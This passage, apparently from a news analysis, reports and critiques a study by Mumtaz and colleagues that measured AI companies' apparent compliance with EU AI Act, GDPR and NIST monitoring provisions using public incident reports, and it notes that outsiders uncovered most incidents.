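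The researchers compared the incidents with nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US standards agency NIST. Software searched the incident reports for words suggesting that a company had, for example, monitored its system, notified the authorities or withdrawn a product. It then classed the company as compliant, partly compliant or non-compliant with each relevant provision, or recorded that there was too little evidence.

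The software found no sign of the monitoring described in the AI Act in 77.1 per cent of incidents. Compliance with the voluntary NIST framework seemed better, and was high in 48.8 per cent of incidents, but mainly because companies often withdrew or suspended a system after it had caused harm. Evidence of continuous monitoring appeared in only 9.4 per cent. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but there was too little evidence to judge compliance in 92.2 per cent of them.

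These figures do not show that companies broke the law. "Non-compliant" means that the software found no mention of a measure in public reports, and a company may have monitored its product without this being reported. The sample begins four years before the EU adopted the AI Act. The monitoring provision covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed its rules for those until at least December 2027, so most of these companies probably had no legal duty under it to monitor their products when the incidents occurred.

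Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to the difference between incidents that companies found themselves and those that outsiders found. They classed 87.5 per cent of the first group as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, against 5.3 per cent of the second. They acknowledge that the first group contained only 24 incidents, that companies which monitor their systems may be better run in general, and that problems fixed quietly never reach the database.

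A more basic problem is that the software treated how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company had monitored the system. A company that found its own fault was therefore likely, almost by definition, to count as compliant. The gap was much smaller under the NIST framework, at 95.8 against 58.1 per cent, though that score also includes monitoring.

Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that binding duties with penalties appear to work better than voluntary approaches when the duties are specific enough to leave records. That may be right, but their results can't establish it, because the voluntary framework scored highest and the three sets of provisions have different requirements, so their scores aren't comparable. The more useful finding is that journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought 95 per cent of these incidents to light. The share for all AI failures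 is probably lower, but a code or law that relies on companies to report their own failures would miss many of the incidents that outsiders now find.
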